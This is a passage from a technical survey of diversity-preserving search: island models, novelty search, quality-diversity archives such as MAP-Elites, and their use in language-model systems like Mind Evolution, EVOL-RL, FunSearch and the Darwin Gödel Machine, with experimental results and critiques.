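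With 20 blocks, a single search has about a one-in-a-million chance of making every choice correctly, and 20 independent searches have only a 0.002% chance that any of them succeeds. Suppose instead that after each block, migration replaces every stuck search with a copy of a successful one. The group then fails only if all 20 searches choose wrongly in the same block. The chance of this happening in any of the 20 blocks is 0.002%, so the group succeeds 99.998% of the time. This calculation assumes perfect copying, but Sudholt reports a proof that a real island model also finds the solution with very high probability if the migration is timed right.

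Migration should happen only after the score for zeros stops rising, because otherwise an island that chose zeros may overwrite one that chose ones. The islands also need enough time between migrations to become different again. In LOLZ, the copied string includes digits for later blocks that do not yet affect its score. Random mutations scramble these digits separately on each island, so the islands make nearly independent choices when they reach those blocks.

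Both requirements are harder to meet with a reasoning model. A verifier that checks only the final answer doesn't show which unfinished solutions are stuck. After migration, the same model continues the same text on several islands, so the continuations may be similar.

On some problems, migration is mostly harmful. In one of Sudholt's examples, a search looks for a route that uses every edge of a graph exactly once, and the graph is two loops joined at a point. When the search first reaches the junction, it takes a slow path with probability 1/3. For m edges, the slow path takes time of order m⁴ and the fast one takes time of order m³. With λ isolated islands, the chance that all take the slow path is 3^(−λ), so five islands reduce it to 0.4%. If the islands exchange solutions too often, the path taken by the first island to reach the junction can spread to all the others, and even a very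 large number of islands gives little speed-up.

Frequent migration rescues failed islands that would otherwise stay stuck, but it makes the islands behave like one population, so their choices are no longer independent. Migration also spreads any high-scoring solution, including those that exploit flaws in the scoring. The best migration rate depends on how quickly a wrong choice lowers the score, which users seldom know in advance.

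### Islands in language-model search

*Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee et al., January 2025) introduced Mind Evolution, an early system to use islands for problems stated in ordinary language. It searched for travel plans and meeting schedules that satisfied a list of constraints. A program scored each plan and described its errors, and a language model then discussed them and wrote a new plan.

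The default version had four islands and ran for up to ten generations, with at most 800 candidates in total. After each island's turn, the system copied that island's five best plans to the next island in a ring. Every three generations, it also emptied the two islands with the lowest average scores and refilled them with strong plans from the whole population. To keep these plans varied, the language model chose five from the top fifteen that differed substantially from one another.

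The team tested the island model on the hardest trip-planning problems, which involve ten cities. The search solved 87.5% of them with four islands and 77.4% with a single population, both limited to 800 candidates. This suggests that islands helped, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of isolation from that of migration and refilling. The isolation was also weak, because the islands took turns and a plan that stayed in each island's top five could reach all four within one generation.

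On TravelPlanner, a set of travel problems with budgets and preferences, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 55.6% of the problems with up to 800 independent attempts and 95.6% with Mind Evolution. Much of this gap probably comes from feedback, which the independent attempts did not receive. When the team added components one at a time, written error reports raised the success rate from 76.1% to 91.1%. Having the model choose varied plans for refilling islands, instead of taking the highest-scoring ones, raised it to 95.6%.

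Later systems for writing programs limit migration more carefully. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source system that copies strong programs between islands but never an island's best one, so each island keeps its own best program. A program can migrate only once from the island where it originated. It arrives without its history, so the model isn't given the earlier versions that led to it.

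The team compared three arrangements of islands on the problem of packing 32 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Only the ring beat the score reported for Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. A complete network did only slightly better on average than no migration. This fits the theory that too much migration reduces variety, but the margins are tiny. The best result in the paper is 2.93957, about 0.06% above AlphaEvolve's 2.93794. One of three runs of the full system on the same problem fell 0.16% short of AlphaEvolve, so the ranking of arrangements could easily depend on chance.

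*AdaEvolve* (2026) adjusts how much computation each island receives. It treats the choice of island as a bandit problem, named after slot machines with unknown payouts, and at each step picks the island with the highest value of

R/V + √(2 ln N / n).

R/V is the island's average recent improvement, N is the total number of steps so far, and n is the number of steps this island has received. The second term grows while an island receives no steps, so the system eventually returns to it. The system measures each improvement relative to the best score on any island. If one island rises from 100 to 110 and another from 1 to 1.5, the first improvement counts as 0.1 and the second as 0.005, although the second is the larger percentage gain. This avoids using computation on small improvements to poor programs, but it also gives little support to an unusual approach that starts with a low score.

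If every island stalls, the system creates a new one from a randomly chosen stored program. The paper tests these features on a circle-packing problem and on a task that asks for a program to filter a noisy signal, with three runs of each version:

| Version | Circle packing | Signal filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.629 | 0.718 |
| Islands take equal turns | 2.618 | 0.619 |
| Two islands throughout | 2.619 | 0.551 |
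| Five islands throughout | 2.589 | 0.609 |
| No new high-level tactics when progress stalls | 2.521 | 0.548 |

The full system did best on both tasks, but the filtering result is less clear. Its score of 0.718 is reported as an average, yet the paper's main results give 0.718 as the best run and 0.698 as the average. In a filtering run that the paper describes in detail, which also reached 0.718, the system never created a new island, so island creation can't explain that run's lead over a fixed number of islands. Removing the suggestions of new tactics, which are unrelated to islands, caused the largest loss on both tasks.

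### Swapping instead of copying

Migration usually copies a solution, so successful candidates take up more of the population each time. EvoDiverse, the system in *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (Wang, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026), instead swaps candidates between two pools. It adapts parallel tempering, a method from statistical physics. The "cold" pool has strong selection, and the "hot" pool has weak selection so that it explores more widely.

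Ordinary migration works badly between such pools. Most candidates from the hot pool score too low to survive in the cold one, while candidates from the cold pool score so well that they can take over the hot one. EvoDiverse therefore picks one candidate from each pool and swaps them with probability

min{1, exp[−c(h_hot − h_cold)]},

where h is a score to be minimised and c grows with the difference in selection strength between the pools. If the hot pool's candidate is better, the swap always happens. If it is worse by 0.5 and c is 2, the swap happens 37% of the time. Because the candidates trade places, a swap doesn't increase the number of copies of either one. The system adjusts c during the run so that roughly 30% to 50% of proposed swaps succeed.

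Wang and colleagues tested EvoDiverse on designing possible inhibitors of two proteins, with a limit of 10,000 evaluations per protein. It maintained higher average scores than a standard evolutionary search that used the same language model, and it still produced many different molecules. But EvoDiverse also prompts the model for new molecular structures in the hot pool and for refinements in the cold pool, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the swap rule.

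### A different model on each island

Islands that all use the same language model still share its biases. *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) gave each of four islands a different model: GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Mixing models increased variety in ModeBench, and the effect can be large. Suppose one model uses the first of two methods 99% of the time and another uses it 30% of the time. Ten answers from the first model have only a 9.6% chance of including both methods, while five answers from each model have a 99.8% chance.

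In an experiment published in May 2026, Donaghy and Rastogi used Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. Each island stored the best program it found for each combination of two behaviours: the program's length multiplied by its survival time, and the share of memory it touched. After each round, an island sent its champion to the others. They added it to their opponents and also stored it if they had no program with that combination of behaviours.

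The researchers compared this mixed ensemble with four islands that all used the same model and with a single island. All three had about 250 model calls per round. They then merged the collections from the four islands:

| Arrangement | Cells filled | QD-score |
|---|---|---|
| One island | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four islands, same model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four islands, different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

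The uniform ensemble filled slightly fewer cells than the single island, so splitting the search didn't widen it in this case. Mixing the models did widen it, with 42–48% of the champions an island received in the mixed ensemble falling into cells it had not filled, compared with 9–35% in the uniform ensembles.

The evidence on quality is weaker. The QD-score depends on fitness, which in Core War depends on the opponents, and each arrangement builds up its own set of opponents. The paper is also inconsistent, since according to one caption the uniform ensemble finished with the highest QD-score. Testing against a fixed set of programs written by people is fairer. The mixed ensemble's champions did best on this test for all four models, but for three of them they led the uniform ensemble's by less than seven percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the mixed ensemble scored 85.0% and the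 uniform ensemble 82.5%, with standard deviations of about 9 and 11 points.

The experiment covers a single game with few repeated runs. The models also have different prices, so equal numbers of calls don't cost the same. The champions also served as opponents, so some of the benefit may come from more varied competition instead of more varied program-writing. Mixing models can correct a preference only if the models differ in it. If each of the four has a 0.1% chance of producing a particular solution, a hundred calls have about a 10% chance of finding it, whether they go to one model or all four.

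## Novelty search: rewarding what has not been seen

Fitness sharing, crowding and islands protect a wider range of candidates, but they still select for fitness. The population within each niche or island moves towards higher scores, which on deceptive problems leads it away from the solution. Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, ignores the score and selects candidates that behave differently from earlier ones.

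### Deception and stepping stones

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) use a practical definition of deception, under which a problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm guided by fitness is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. Their everyday example is the woven finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart looks like progress but tightens the trap, and escaping requires first pushing them together.

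They argue that an ambitious goal is usually reached through a series of intermediate solutions, or stepping stones, which may look nothing like it. A score that measures closeness to the goal may not reward them. Suppose a simulated two-legged robot is scored by the distance it travels. The first controllers all make it fall over, so the highest score goes to whichever one moves the robot furthest as it falls. Swinging the legs back and forth is part of walking, but selection discards a controller that does this if it makes the robot fall sooner.

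People rarely know the stepping stones to an ambitious goal in advance, so they usually can't reward each one in turn. Novelty search instead rewards any behaviour that differs from what the search has already produced, on the assumption that some of these behaviours will be stepping stones.

This assumption could fail if there are endless ways to be different. Lehman and Stanley reply that many encodings produce the same behaviour, and that physics or walls limit which behaviours are possible. Simple behaviours also run out. Once the robots have fallen over in all the easy ways, they can only do something new by staying upright for longer. Whether this works depends on the problem, so experiments have to test the argument.

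### Measuring novelty

The novelty of a candidate x is its sparseness, the mean distance to its k nearest neighbours in behaviour space:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ), for i from 1 to k,

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of past candidates that were novel when they appeared. A new candidate enters the archive if its sparseness exceeds a threshold.

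Suppose k is 3 and a robot's behaviour is its final position. A robot that stops 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 units from its three nearest neighbours has a sparseness of 0.2. One that stops 4, 5 and 6 units from its neighbours has a sparseness of 5, so the algorithm is more likely to select it as a parent, even if it is further from the goal. The archive records places that the population has since left, so a robot that returns to one of them usually has low sparseness. The rest of the evolutionary algorithm stays the same.

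### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots in two mazes with dead ends near the goal. A small neural network steered each robot, using distance sensors and a compass that pointed to the goal. The networks evolved through NEAT, an algorithm that starts with simple networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. One version selected robots by how close they finished to the goal, another by the novelty of their final position, and a third at random. Lehman and Stanley ran each version 40 times per maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

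| Selection | Medium maze: runs solved | Mean evaluations | Hard maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 18,274 | 39 |
| Fitness | 40 | 56,334 | 3 |
| Random | 21 | – | 4 |

On the hard maze, robots must first move through areas with much lower fitness, and selecting for fitness did no better than selecting at random. (A later passage in the paper gives 4 successes for fitness instead of 3, which does not change the conclusion.) NEAT includes fitness sharing, so this is direct evidence that sharing alone does not overcome deception.

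Novelty search also outperformed fitness-based search on a task other than mazes. In 50 runs with the two-legged robot, its walkers covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for fitness-based search. The best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best from fitness-based search covered 6.8 metres.

### When the behaviour description matters

Novelty search ignores the score, but it still depends on the designer's choice of behaviour descriptor, which in the mazes is final position. Lehman and Stanley varied this description, and the size of the space, on the hard maze:

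| Variation | Result |
|---|---|
| Archive limited to the latest 250 entries | 40 of 40 runs solved |
| Position recorded 200 times per run, giving 400 numbers | No significant loss |
| Final position recorded only as one of 16 squares | Solved, but about three times slower |
| Behaviour described only by distance from the goal | 11 of 40 runs solved |
| Two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 runs solved |

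The description can therefore be much coarser or richer than a single exact position. The 400-number result is surprising because the number of possible behaviours grows exponentially with the length of the description. Lehman and Stanley suggest that NEAT helps because it tries simple networks first, and erratic routes generally need complex ones. Another algorithm might lack this protection.

Distance from the goal is a worse description than a coarse grid because it groups the wrong robots together. It treats a robot stuck behind a wall ten units from the goal the same as one ten units away on the open route, so finding the first makes the second score as less novel. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, generalize this by comparing candidates by how likely their descendants are to reach each level of fitness. Merging two candidates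 saves effort if their prospects are the same, but can hide a stepping stone if they differ. Experiments on an artificial problem and several mazes support this. Kistemaker and Whiteson also point out that the designer must know which features affect fitness, but not how they affect it.

The open maze is novelty search's most serious failure. With two walls missing, a robot can always do something new by wandering further into the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze. Fitness-based search did no better, succeeding in 2 of 100 runs, so the maze was hard for both methods, but novelty search had lost nearly all of its earlier advantage.

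Later researchers found the same weakness on other problems. In *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, Cuccu and Gomez (2011) found that selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for fitness on a task with many more possible solutions. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) reports that irrelevant features in the description can hurt performance even if the space is not especially large, which matches what Pugh and colleagues found with their direction descriptor.

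A common remedy is to select for fitness as well as novelty. *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics* (2013) rescales both scores to a common range and selects by their weighted sum. The weight is difficult to choose, because too much weight on fitness brings back the problem of deception, while too little lets the search wander again. Lehman and Stanley instead suggest rewarding novelty only in candidates that pass a basic test, called a minimal criterion.

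### Novelty search with local competition

A weighted sum also compares each candidate's fitness with that of every other candidate, which is a problem if some kinds of solution are easier to improve than others. When researchers evolve virtual creatures to move, for example, the population tends to converge on whichever body shape is easiest to make fast.

*Evolving A Diversity Of Creatures Through Novelty Search And Local Competition* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) avoids this by giving each creature two separate scores, one for the novelty of its body shape and one for how well it performs against the creatures most similar to it. If a heavy crawler moves at 2 units per second and its nearest neighbours in shape move at 1, it scores well on local competition, even if a lighter creature with a different shape moves at 10.

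The algorithm ranks candidates by Pareto dominance instead of adding the two scores. One candidate dominates another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. Unlike crowding, the method also rewards candidates for moving into unexplored regions. In the experiment, a single run with local competition produced a greater variety of creatures that could move well than a single run with global competition did.

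### EVOL-RL: majority for selection, novelty for variation

Text is more like the open maze than the closed one, because a language model can always reword a solution. Methods that reward novelty in reasoning models therefore usually also measure correctness.

In EVOL-RL, the method in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, that measure is agreement among the model's own answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each problem and, because it trains without the correct answers, the most common final answer is treated as correct. The update then uses a random 32 of these solutions. An earlier method, TTRL, rewards solutions only for agreeing with the majority, which reinforces whatever the model already tends to answer.

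EVOL-RL adds a novelty score, based on the embedding of each solution's reasoning:

u = 1 − (s̄ + m)/2,

where s̄ is the solution's mean similarity to others on its own side of the vote, and m is its highest similarity to any other solution in the group. The method rescales u to run from 0 to 1 within each side. Majority solutions then receive rewards from 0.5 to 1, and minority solutions from −1 to −0.5, with the more novel ones higher in each band. Two further changes to GRPO, an entropy bonus and a looser limit on increases in probability, also help to keep the rollouts varied.

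The table shows results after training on the MATH problem set without its answers. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@16, in per cent.

| Model | Test | Untrained | TTRL | EVOL-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 10.0 / 32.4 | 12.1 / 23.2 | 20.7 / 47.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 6.8 / 28.6 | 17.5 / 39.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 12.0 / 39.4 | 16.7 / 37.6 | 26.0 / 51.7 |
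| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 8.2 / 30.8 | 15.6 / 35.9 | 21.6 / 43.1 |

TTRL collapsed most severely when it trained on the 30 AIME 2024 problems. The smaller model's pass@1 and pass@16 on those problems were both 16.7%, so it solved five problems in essentially every attempt and the other 25 in none. EVOL-RL reached 20.6% pass@1 and 40.9% pass@16.

Novelty accounts for only part of the improvement. When the smaller model trained on a set of 500 MATH problems, removing the novelty score lowered pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0%, about the same as TTRL's score. When it trained on AIME 2024, removing the novelty score lowered pass@16 on AIME 2025 only from 42.0% to 37.4%, while removing the entropy bonus lowered it to 27.8%.

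EVOL-RL measures novelty only against the current group, without an archive, so in this respect it is closer to fitness sharing than to novelty search. The rescaling also means that the most distinctive majority solution always gets the full reward of 1, even if all the majority solutions are nearly identical. In that case the novelty score may mostly reflect small differences in wording. To check the embeddings, the researchers asked a language model whether pairs of solutions used the same approach. Its answers matched the embeddings on 84% of pairs, but all the pairs tested came from the most and least similar thirds, so the test left out borderline cases.

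A wrong answer normally loses probability, however unusual it is, but it can gain probability when the answers are very scattered. Suppose the rewards for majority and minority answers average the middle of their bands, 0.75 and −0.75. If the most common answer has a share p of the rollouts, the group mean is 1.5p − 0.75. When p is below one sixth, the mean is below −0.5, so the most unusual minority solutions receive a positive advantage whether or not they are correct.

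Some tolerance for minority answers is useful because the majority may be wrong. Over 180 training steps with TTRL, the share of wrong-majority problems with at least one correct rollout fell from 46.6% to 34.4%. EVOL-RL kept this share at about 50%, preserving correct alternatives but not making them more common over the full run.

### Outcome-based exploration: bonuses for rare answers

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) makes the space of behaviours small by considering only the final answer. The models gave fewer than 50 different answers per problem on average, even with many samples, so it is practical to count how often each answer has appeared during training. These counts serve as a simple archive.

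They wanted to counter a loss of variety that spreads from solved problems to unsolved ones. In their experiments, models in training gave fewer different answers to unsolved problems than the base model did with the same number of samples. GRPO makes no direct update on a problem when every rollout fails, so this narrowing came from training the model to concentrate on the answers to solved problems.

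If answer a has appeared N times for a problem, a rollout that gives it receives the bonus

b = min(1, 1/√N).

A new answer gets a bonus of 1, one seen four times gets 0.5, and one seen a hundred times gets 0.1. This is an upper-confidence-bound (UCB) bonus, from the same family as the rule AdaEvolve uses to choose islands. Training multiplies the bonus b by 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B or 0.2 for Qwen-2.5-7B and adds the result to the GRPO advantage. The tokens of the final answer do not receive the bonus, because otherwise the model could get it by attaching a random number to its usual reasoning.

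With this plain bonus, the models solved more of the training problems, but their test results did not improve consistently. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus makes the model return to answers that have already proved wrong. A wrong answer to a math problem will always be wrong, yet it still receives a bonus of 0.71 when its count reaches two.

They tried two main alternatives. UCB-Con subtracts a constant from the bonus. A constant of 0.5 rewards answers seen fewer than four times and penalises those seen more than four times. Batch ignores history and penalises an answer for each copy of it in the current group. The table shows test results at the end of training on the medium-difficulty problems, averaged over three seeds.

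| Method | Llama pass@1 | Llama pass@32 | Qwen pass@1 | Qwen pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.6% | 36.2% | 39.9% | 58.0% |
| Plain bonus | 20.8% | 38.8% | 39.2% | 58.0% |
| UCB-Con | 24.2% | 39.3% | 41.9% | 58.9% |
| Batch | 22.7% | 41.0% | 41.2% | 59.4% |

The gains in pass@32 are fairly uncertain. GRPO's score for Llama had a standard deviation of 3.4 points across seeds, and the Qwen gains were below 1.5 points.

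A wrong but unusual answer can become more or less likely, depending on the rest of the group. If one of eight rollouts is correct, each wrong one has an advantage of −0.38. A bonus of 0.2 for a new answer raises its advantage to −0.18, which still penalizes it. If all eight are wrong, the bonus alone determines the update, so the new wrong answer becomes more likely. This is deliberate, because a model that has never solved a problem has to try something else.

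Correct methods all lead to the same final answer, so the answer doesn't show which method a model used. In the experiments, the Batch model gave more varied answers than GRPO only on unsolved problems, where eight rollouts gave 5.4 different answers on average, compared with 4.8 for GRPO. On solved problems, both models gave about 2.3. Outcome-based exploration can therefore help a model find a correct answer, but it has no direct way to keep several correct methods in use.

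### CoT-Evo: novelty and local quality among reasoning traces

*CoT-Evo* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applies novelty search with local competition to written reasoning, to prepare training examples for small models on chemistry and biology questions. Six combinations of a larger model and a prompt supply the first reasoning traces for each question. Over five rounds, language models combine and revise selected traces, producing up to 21 per question.

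The method turns each trace into an embedding and finds its two nearest neighbours. Novelty N is the mean distance to them, as in the sparseness formula. The local competition score is

L(t) = (1/k) Σ max(R(t) − R(t′), 0),

where k is 2, the sum runs over the neighbours t′, and R is fitness. The method finds the traces that no other trace dominates on N and L, then picks parents from them with probability roughly proportional to L.

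Fitness is the sum of 1 point for a correct final answer, up to 0.3 for suitable length, and 0.1 to 0.5 for accurate use of knowledge, as graded by a language model. A wrong trace can therefore score at most 0.8, while a correct one scores at least 1.1. After each round the method keeps only the six fittest traces, so once there are six correct traces, wrong ones are dropped however novel they are. A wrong trace can still become a parent if it is better than its neighbours, which can be useful because the recombination step repairs wrong traces with ideas from others.

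Feng and colleagues trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters on the results. They compared CoT-Evo with two alternatives: taking the best correct trace from several teachers, and sampling 21 traces from one teacher and keeping the best correct one. Before training, Qwen3-8B put the steps of 37.1% of laboratory protocols in exactly the right order. After training, it did so for 43.4% with several teachers, 36.9% with the best of 21, and 54.4% with CoT-Evo. The comparison isn't quite fair, because one of CoT-Evo's revision steps uses the correct answer to diagnose mistakes.

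A better test of novelty changes only how the system picks parents. On the biology benchmark, all three models did better when parents were chosen by novelty and local competition than when they were chosen by fitness alone or at random. Choosing the fittest improved the traces quickly, but progress stalled within the first few rounds, as expected with premature convergence. The competition is not very local, though, because the population has only six traces, so each trace's two neighbours are two of the five others.

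CoT-Evo uses variety only to find a better result. When the search ends, it keeps the single fittest trace for each question and discards the rest, including any correct traces that took a different approach.

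## MAP-Elites: keeping the best solution of each kind

MAP-Elites returns the best solution it has found of each kind, whereas CoT-Evo returns a single trace per question. MAP-Elites stands for "multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites". Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, designed the method for users who want to see what is possible across a range of designs. For example, an engineer might want the fastest robot for each combination of height and weight, not just the fastest overall.

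### Filling the archive

The user chooses a fitness function and a few features to serve as the behaviour descriptor, then divides the range of each feature into intervals. Each combination of intervals is a cell, and a cell holds at most one solution, its elite. The algorithm places some random solutions in their cells and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick an elite at random, giving every elite the same chance.
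2. Make a changed copy of it by mutation or recombination.
3. Measure the copy's fitness and features.
4. Store the copy if its cell is empty or if it is fitter than the occupant. Otherwise discard it.

In the parcel example, the descriptor could be the number of parcels on board. Any four parcels weigh more than 10 kg, so if the algorithm discards overloaded vans, there are four cells, for zero to three parcels. Suppose mutation flips one digit, and the archive starts with two loads:

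| Step | Parent | Copy | Zero parcels | One parcel | Two parcels | Three parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | Empty | Empty | C, E (9) | B, D, E (14) |
| 1 | C, E | C (6), stored | Empty | C (6) | C, E (9) | B, D, E (14) |
| 2 | B, D, E | D, E (7), discarded | Empty | C (6) | C, E (9) | B, D, E (14) |
| 3 | C | A, C (15), stored | Empty | C (6) | A, C (15) | B, D, E (14) |

Parcel C alone was the worst load in the archive, but it became the parent of the best possible load, A and C together. Single flips can reach that load only from A alone or C alone, because adding any third parcel would overload the van. If new loads had to compete with the whole population, C would have lost to both of the others.

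Researchers usually judge an archive by its coverage and its QD-score. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a solution, which rises here from 50% to 75%. In calculating coverage, Mouret and Clune leave out cells that no run of any method has filled, because some combinations of features may be impossible. The QD-score, which Pugh and colleagues used for their maze robots, is the total fitness of the elites, and it rises here from 23 to 35. Both measures depend on the grid, so they can only be used to compare archives with the same cells. The QD-score also doesn't show how fitness is distributed, since three elites with a fitness of 5 each count as much as one with a fitness of 15.

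### The first experiments

Mouret and Clune tested the algorithm on small neural networks that take eight pixels as input and classify whether there is an object in both the left and right halves. Fitness was the share of the 256 possible patterns that a network classified correctly. The archive was a grid of 512 by 512 cells, with one axis for the total cost of a network's connections and the other for its modularity, or how much it divides into separate groups.

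Mouret and Clune ran MAP-Elites 20 times, along with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, novelty search with local competition, and random sampling. MAP-Elites had the highest coverage and the best average quality, whether quality was averaged over every cell that any method had filled or only over the cells filled in that run. It also found the best single network, even though the ordinary algorithm searched only for that. They suggest that the problem is deceptive. The ordinary algorithm had no way to preserve variety, so it was a weak baseline for such a problem. Mouret and Clune also described the paper as a preliminary draft and said they would repeat its experiments.

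They also traced where elites came from. Most had a parent in a nearby part of the grid, but the full ancestries of four randomly chosen elites often ran through many distant regions. An elite in one cell can therefore be a stepping stone to a better solution in another. Anh Nguyen's team tested this directly in 2015 and found that MAP-Elites produced better solutions in each cell than a separate search for that cell did.

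An archive can also preserve a kind of solution that selection would otherwise eliminate. In earlier work on soft robots, researchers hoped for designs that used a stiff, bone-like material, but the evolved robots rarely contained it, whatever settings the researchers tried. Rewarding the use of bone might have produced too much of it. An archive that uses the amount of bone as a feature keeps the fastest robot found at each amount.

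### When an archive finds better solutions

Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, asked whether an archive also helps a user who wants only the best solution. They compared MAP-Elites with an algorithm much like the TwoMax baseline, in which a new solution replaces the worst member of the population if it is better than that member. Both algorithms could hold the same number of solutions and used the same mutation, so they differed only in which solutions competed with each other.

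One of their problems is to choose at most k of n items with diminishing returns, where an item adds less value to a larger set. In sensor placement, for example, a new sensor adds little where others already cover the area. The archive has one cell for each number of items chosen.

The proof follows the archive as it builds up a set. MAP-Elites first removes items until it finds the empty set, which then stays in its cell. From any set of fewer than k items, diminishing returns guarantee that some item closes at least 1/k of the gap to the best possible value, OPT. Adding that item creates a set for the next cell, and the archive keeps it unless it already has one at least as good. After k additions, the value is at least

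[1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ] × OPT ≥ (1 − 1/e) × OPT,

or about 63% of the best possible. No algorithm that runs in polynomial time can guarantee a larger fraction for all such problems. Each addition requires picking the right elite and flipping exactly the right digit, which takes at most e·n(n + 1) attempts on average. With 100 items and k = 10, the ten additions take at most about 275,000 attempts.

The plain algorithm can get stuck. Qian and colleagues prove that its expected time is exponential on a problem where the task is to choose k points in a network that together touch as many links as possible. The network has two groups of points, and every point is linked to all the points in the other group. The smaller group has exactly k points, so choosing all of them touches every link. Choosing k points from the larger group touches only slightly more than half the links, and the search must exchange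 many points at once to improve on that.

However, that average comes from an extremely rare event. One initial solution has to land in the trap while all the others exceed the limit of k points, and the algorithm then has to fill the population with exact copies of the trapped solution. Escaping then takes so long that the average is exponential even though the event is so unlikely. So the theorem doesn't show that a typical run of the plain algorithm fails.

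Qian and colleagues prove a similar result for set cover, the problem of choosing sets that together contain every element and have the lowest total weight. Their archive has one cell for each number of elements covered. *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Bossek and Sudholt, 2023) shows that MAP-Elites can efficiently find the links with the lowest total weight that connect a network, if its archive has one cell for each number of disconnected pieces.

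In all these proofs, the descriptor measures progress in building a solution, so neighbouring cells hold successive steps. The number of parcels also measures progress in this way. The proofs don't cover arbitrary descriptors, and Pugh and colleagues' maze experiments suggest that an archive helps much less when its descriptor is unrelated to progress.

### Too many cells and lucky elites

Adding cells has drawbacks even when the descriptor is good. As the archive fills, each elite becomes a parent less often, so the search takes longer to build on any given stepping stone. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of features, so an archive can easily have a million. A search with 10,000 evaluations would leave at least 99% of them empty, and most new solutions would be kept without competition.

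One variant, CVT-MAP-Elites, fixes the number of cells in advance. It spreads that many centres through the descriptor space and assigns each solution to the nearest one. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) points out that centres chosen beforehand may miss some possible behaviours. *Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) adds that a grid works poorly when the reachable behaviours have gaps between them, have no upper limit, or form a complicated shape.

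Noisy scores can also let an elite that was lucky once keep its cell indefinitely. Suppose every candidate for a cell can solve 50% of tasks, but the system tests each on only ten. After 20 candidates, there is about a two-thirds chance that the occupant has a recorded score of 8 or more. A candidate that can solve 60% of tasks has only a 5% chance of beating a score of 8.

Language models add to this noise, since the same prompt can produce a good program once and a bad one the next time. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) therefore rescore their elites at intervals in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*. This removes some elites that scored well by luck, but it uses evaluations that could have gone to new candidates.

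### Archives of programs

MAP-Elites works with any method of making the changed copy, including prompting a language model. Later systems followed the design of Google DeepMind's FunSearch, described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2024). A model reads earlier programs and writes a new one, an evaluator runs it, and the system keeps promising programs for later prompts. FunSearch found new constructions for the cap set problem (how many points a grid can hold with no three in a line) and new rules for packing items into bins.

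FunSearch divides its programs among islands. Within each island, it groups programs that get the same score on each input, so a group resembles a cell, except that it can hold many programs. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites. OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same type, also combines islands with an archive in which new programs compete for cells.

*TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenEvolve's archive to decide how many programs to request at once. Each island starts with five per request. If three requests in a row replace no elite, the number rises by two, up to seven. If each of the three replaces an elite, the number falls by two, to a minimum of one. This makes stalled islands search more widely and reduces redundant programs on successful ones. The system got better results than its baselines for the same spending, but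 because OpenEvolve also has the archive, the experiment tests only these controls.

Guo and colleagues keep the language model fixed and evolve about 32,000 numbers placed before the prompt to steer the model's output. Their archive sorts programs by meaning, length, complexity and style, such as recursive or iterative. On programming and creative writing tasks, its coverage was 46% higher than that of an earlier method in which language models both write and classify the texts. Their practical result is more informative, because coverage measures the same features that the search tries to vary. Archives of varied programs helped to generate tests that caught 34% more edge cases. In *DéjàQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026), the archive instead holds mathematics problems that evolve while a model trains on them.

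### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to programs that rewrite themselves. The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit and run code. In each round, the system picks an agent from the archive. That agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The underlying language model doesn't change.

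This archive keeps every agent that runs and can still edit code, even those that score badly. It doesn't divide agents into cells or replace any of them. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, which favors good agents that the search has explored less.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The line of descent to the best SWE-bench agent included two drops in score. A search that always modified its highest-scoring agent would have abandoned that line at each drop. One or both drops may have been noise, since the score of an agent that solves half of 60 tasks has a standard error of about six percentage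 points.

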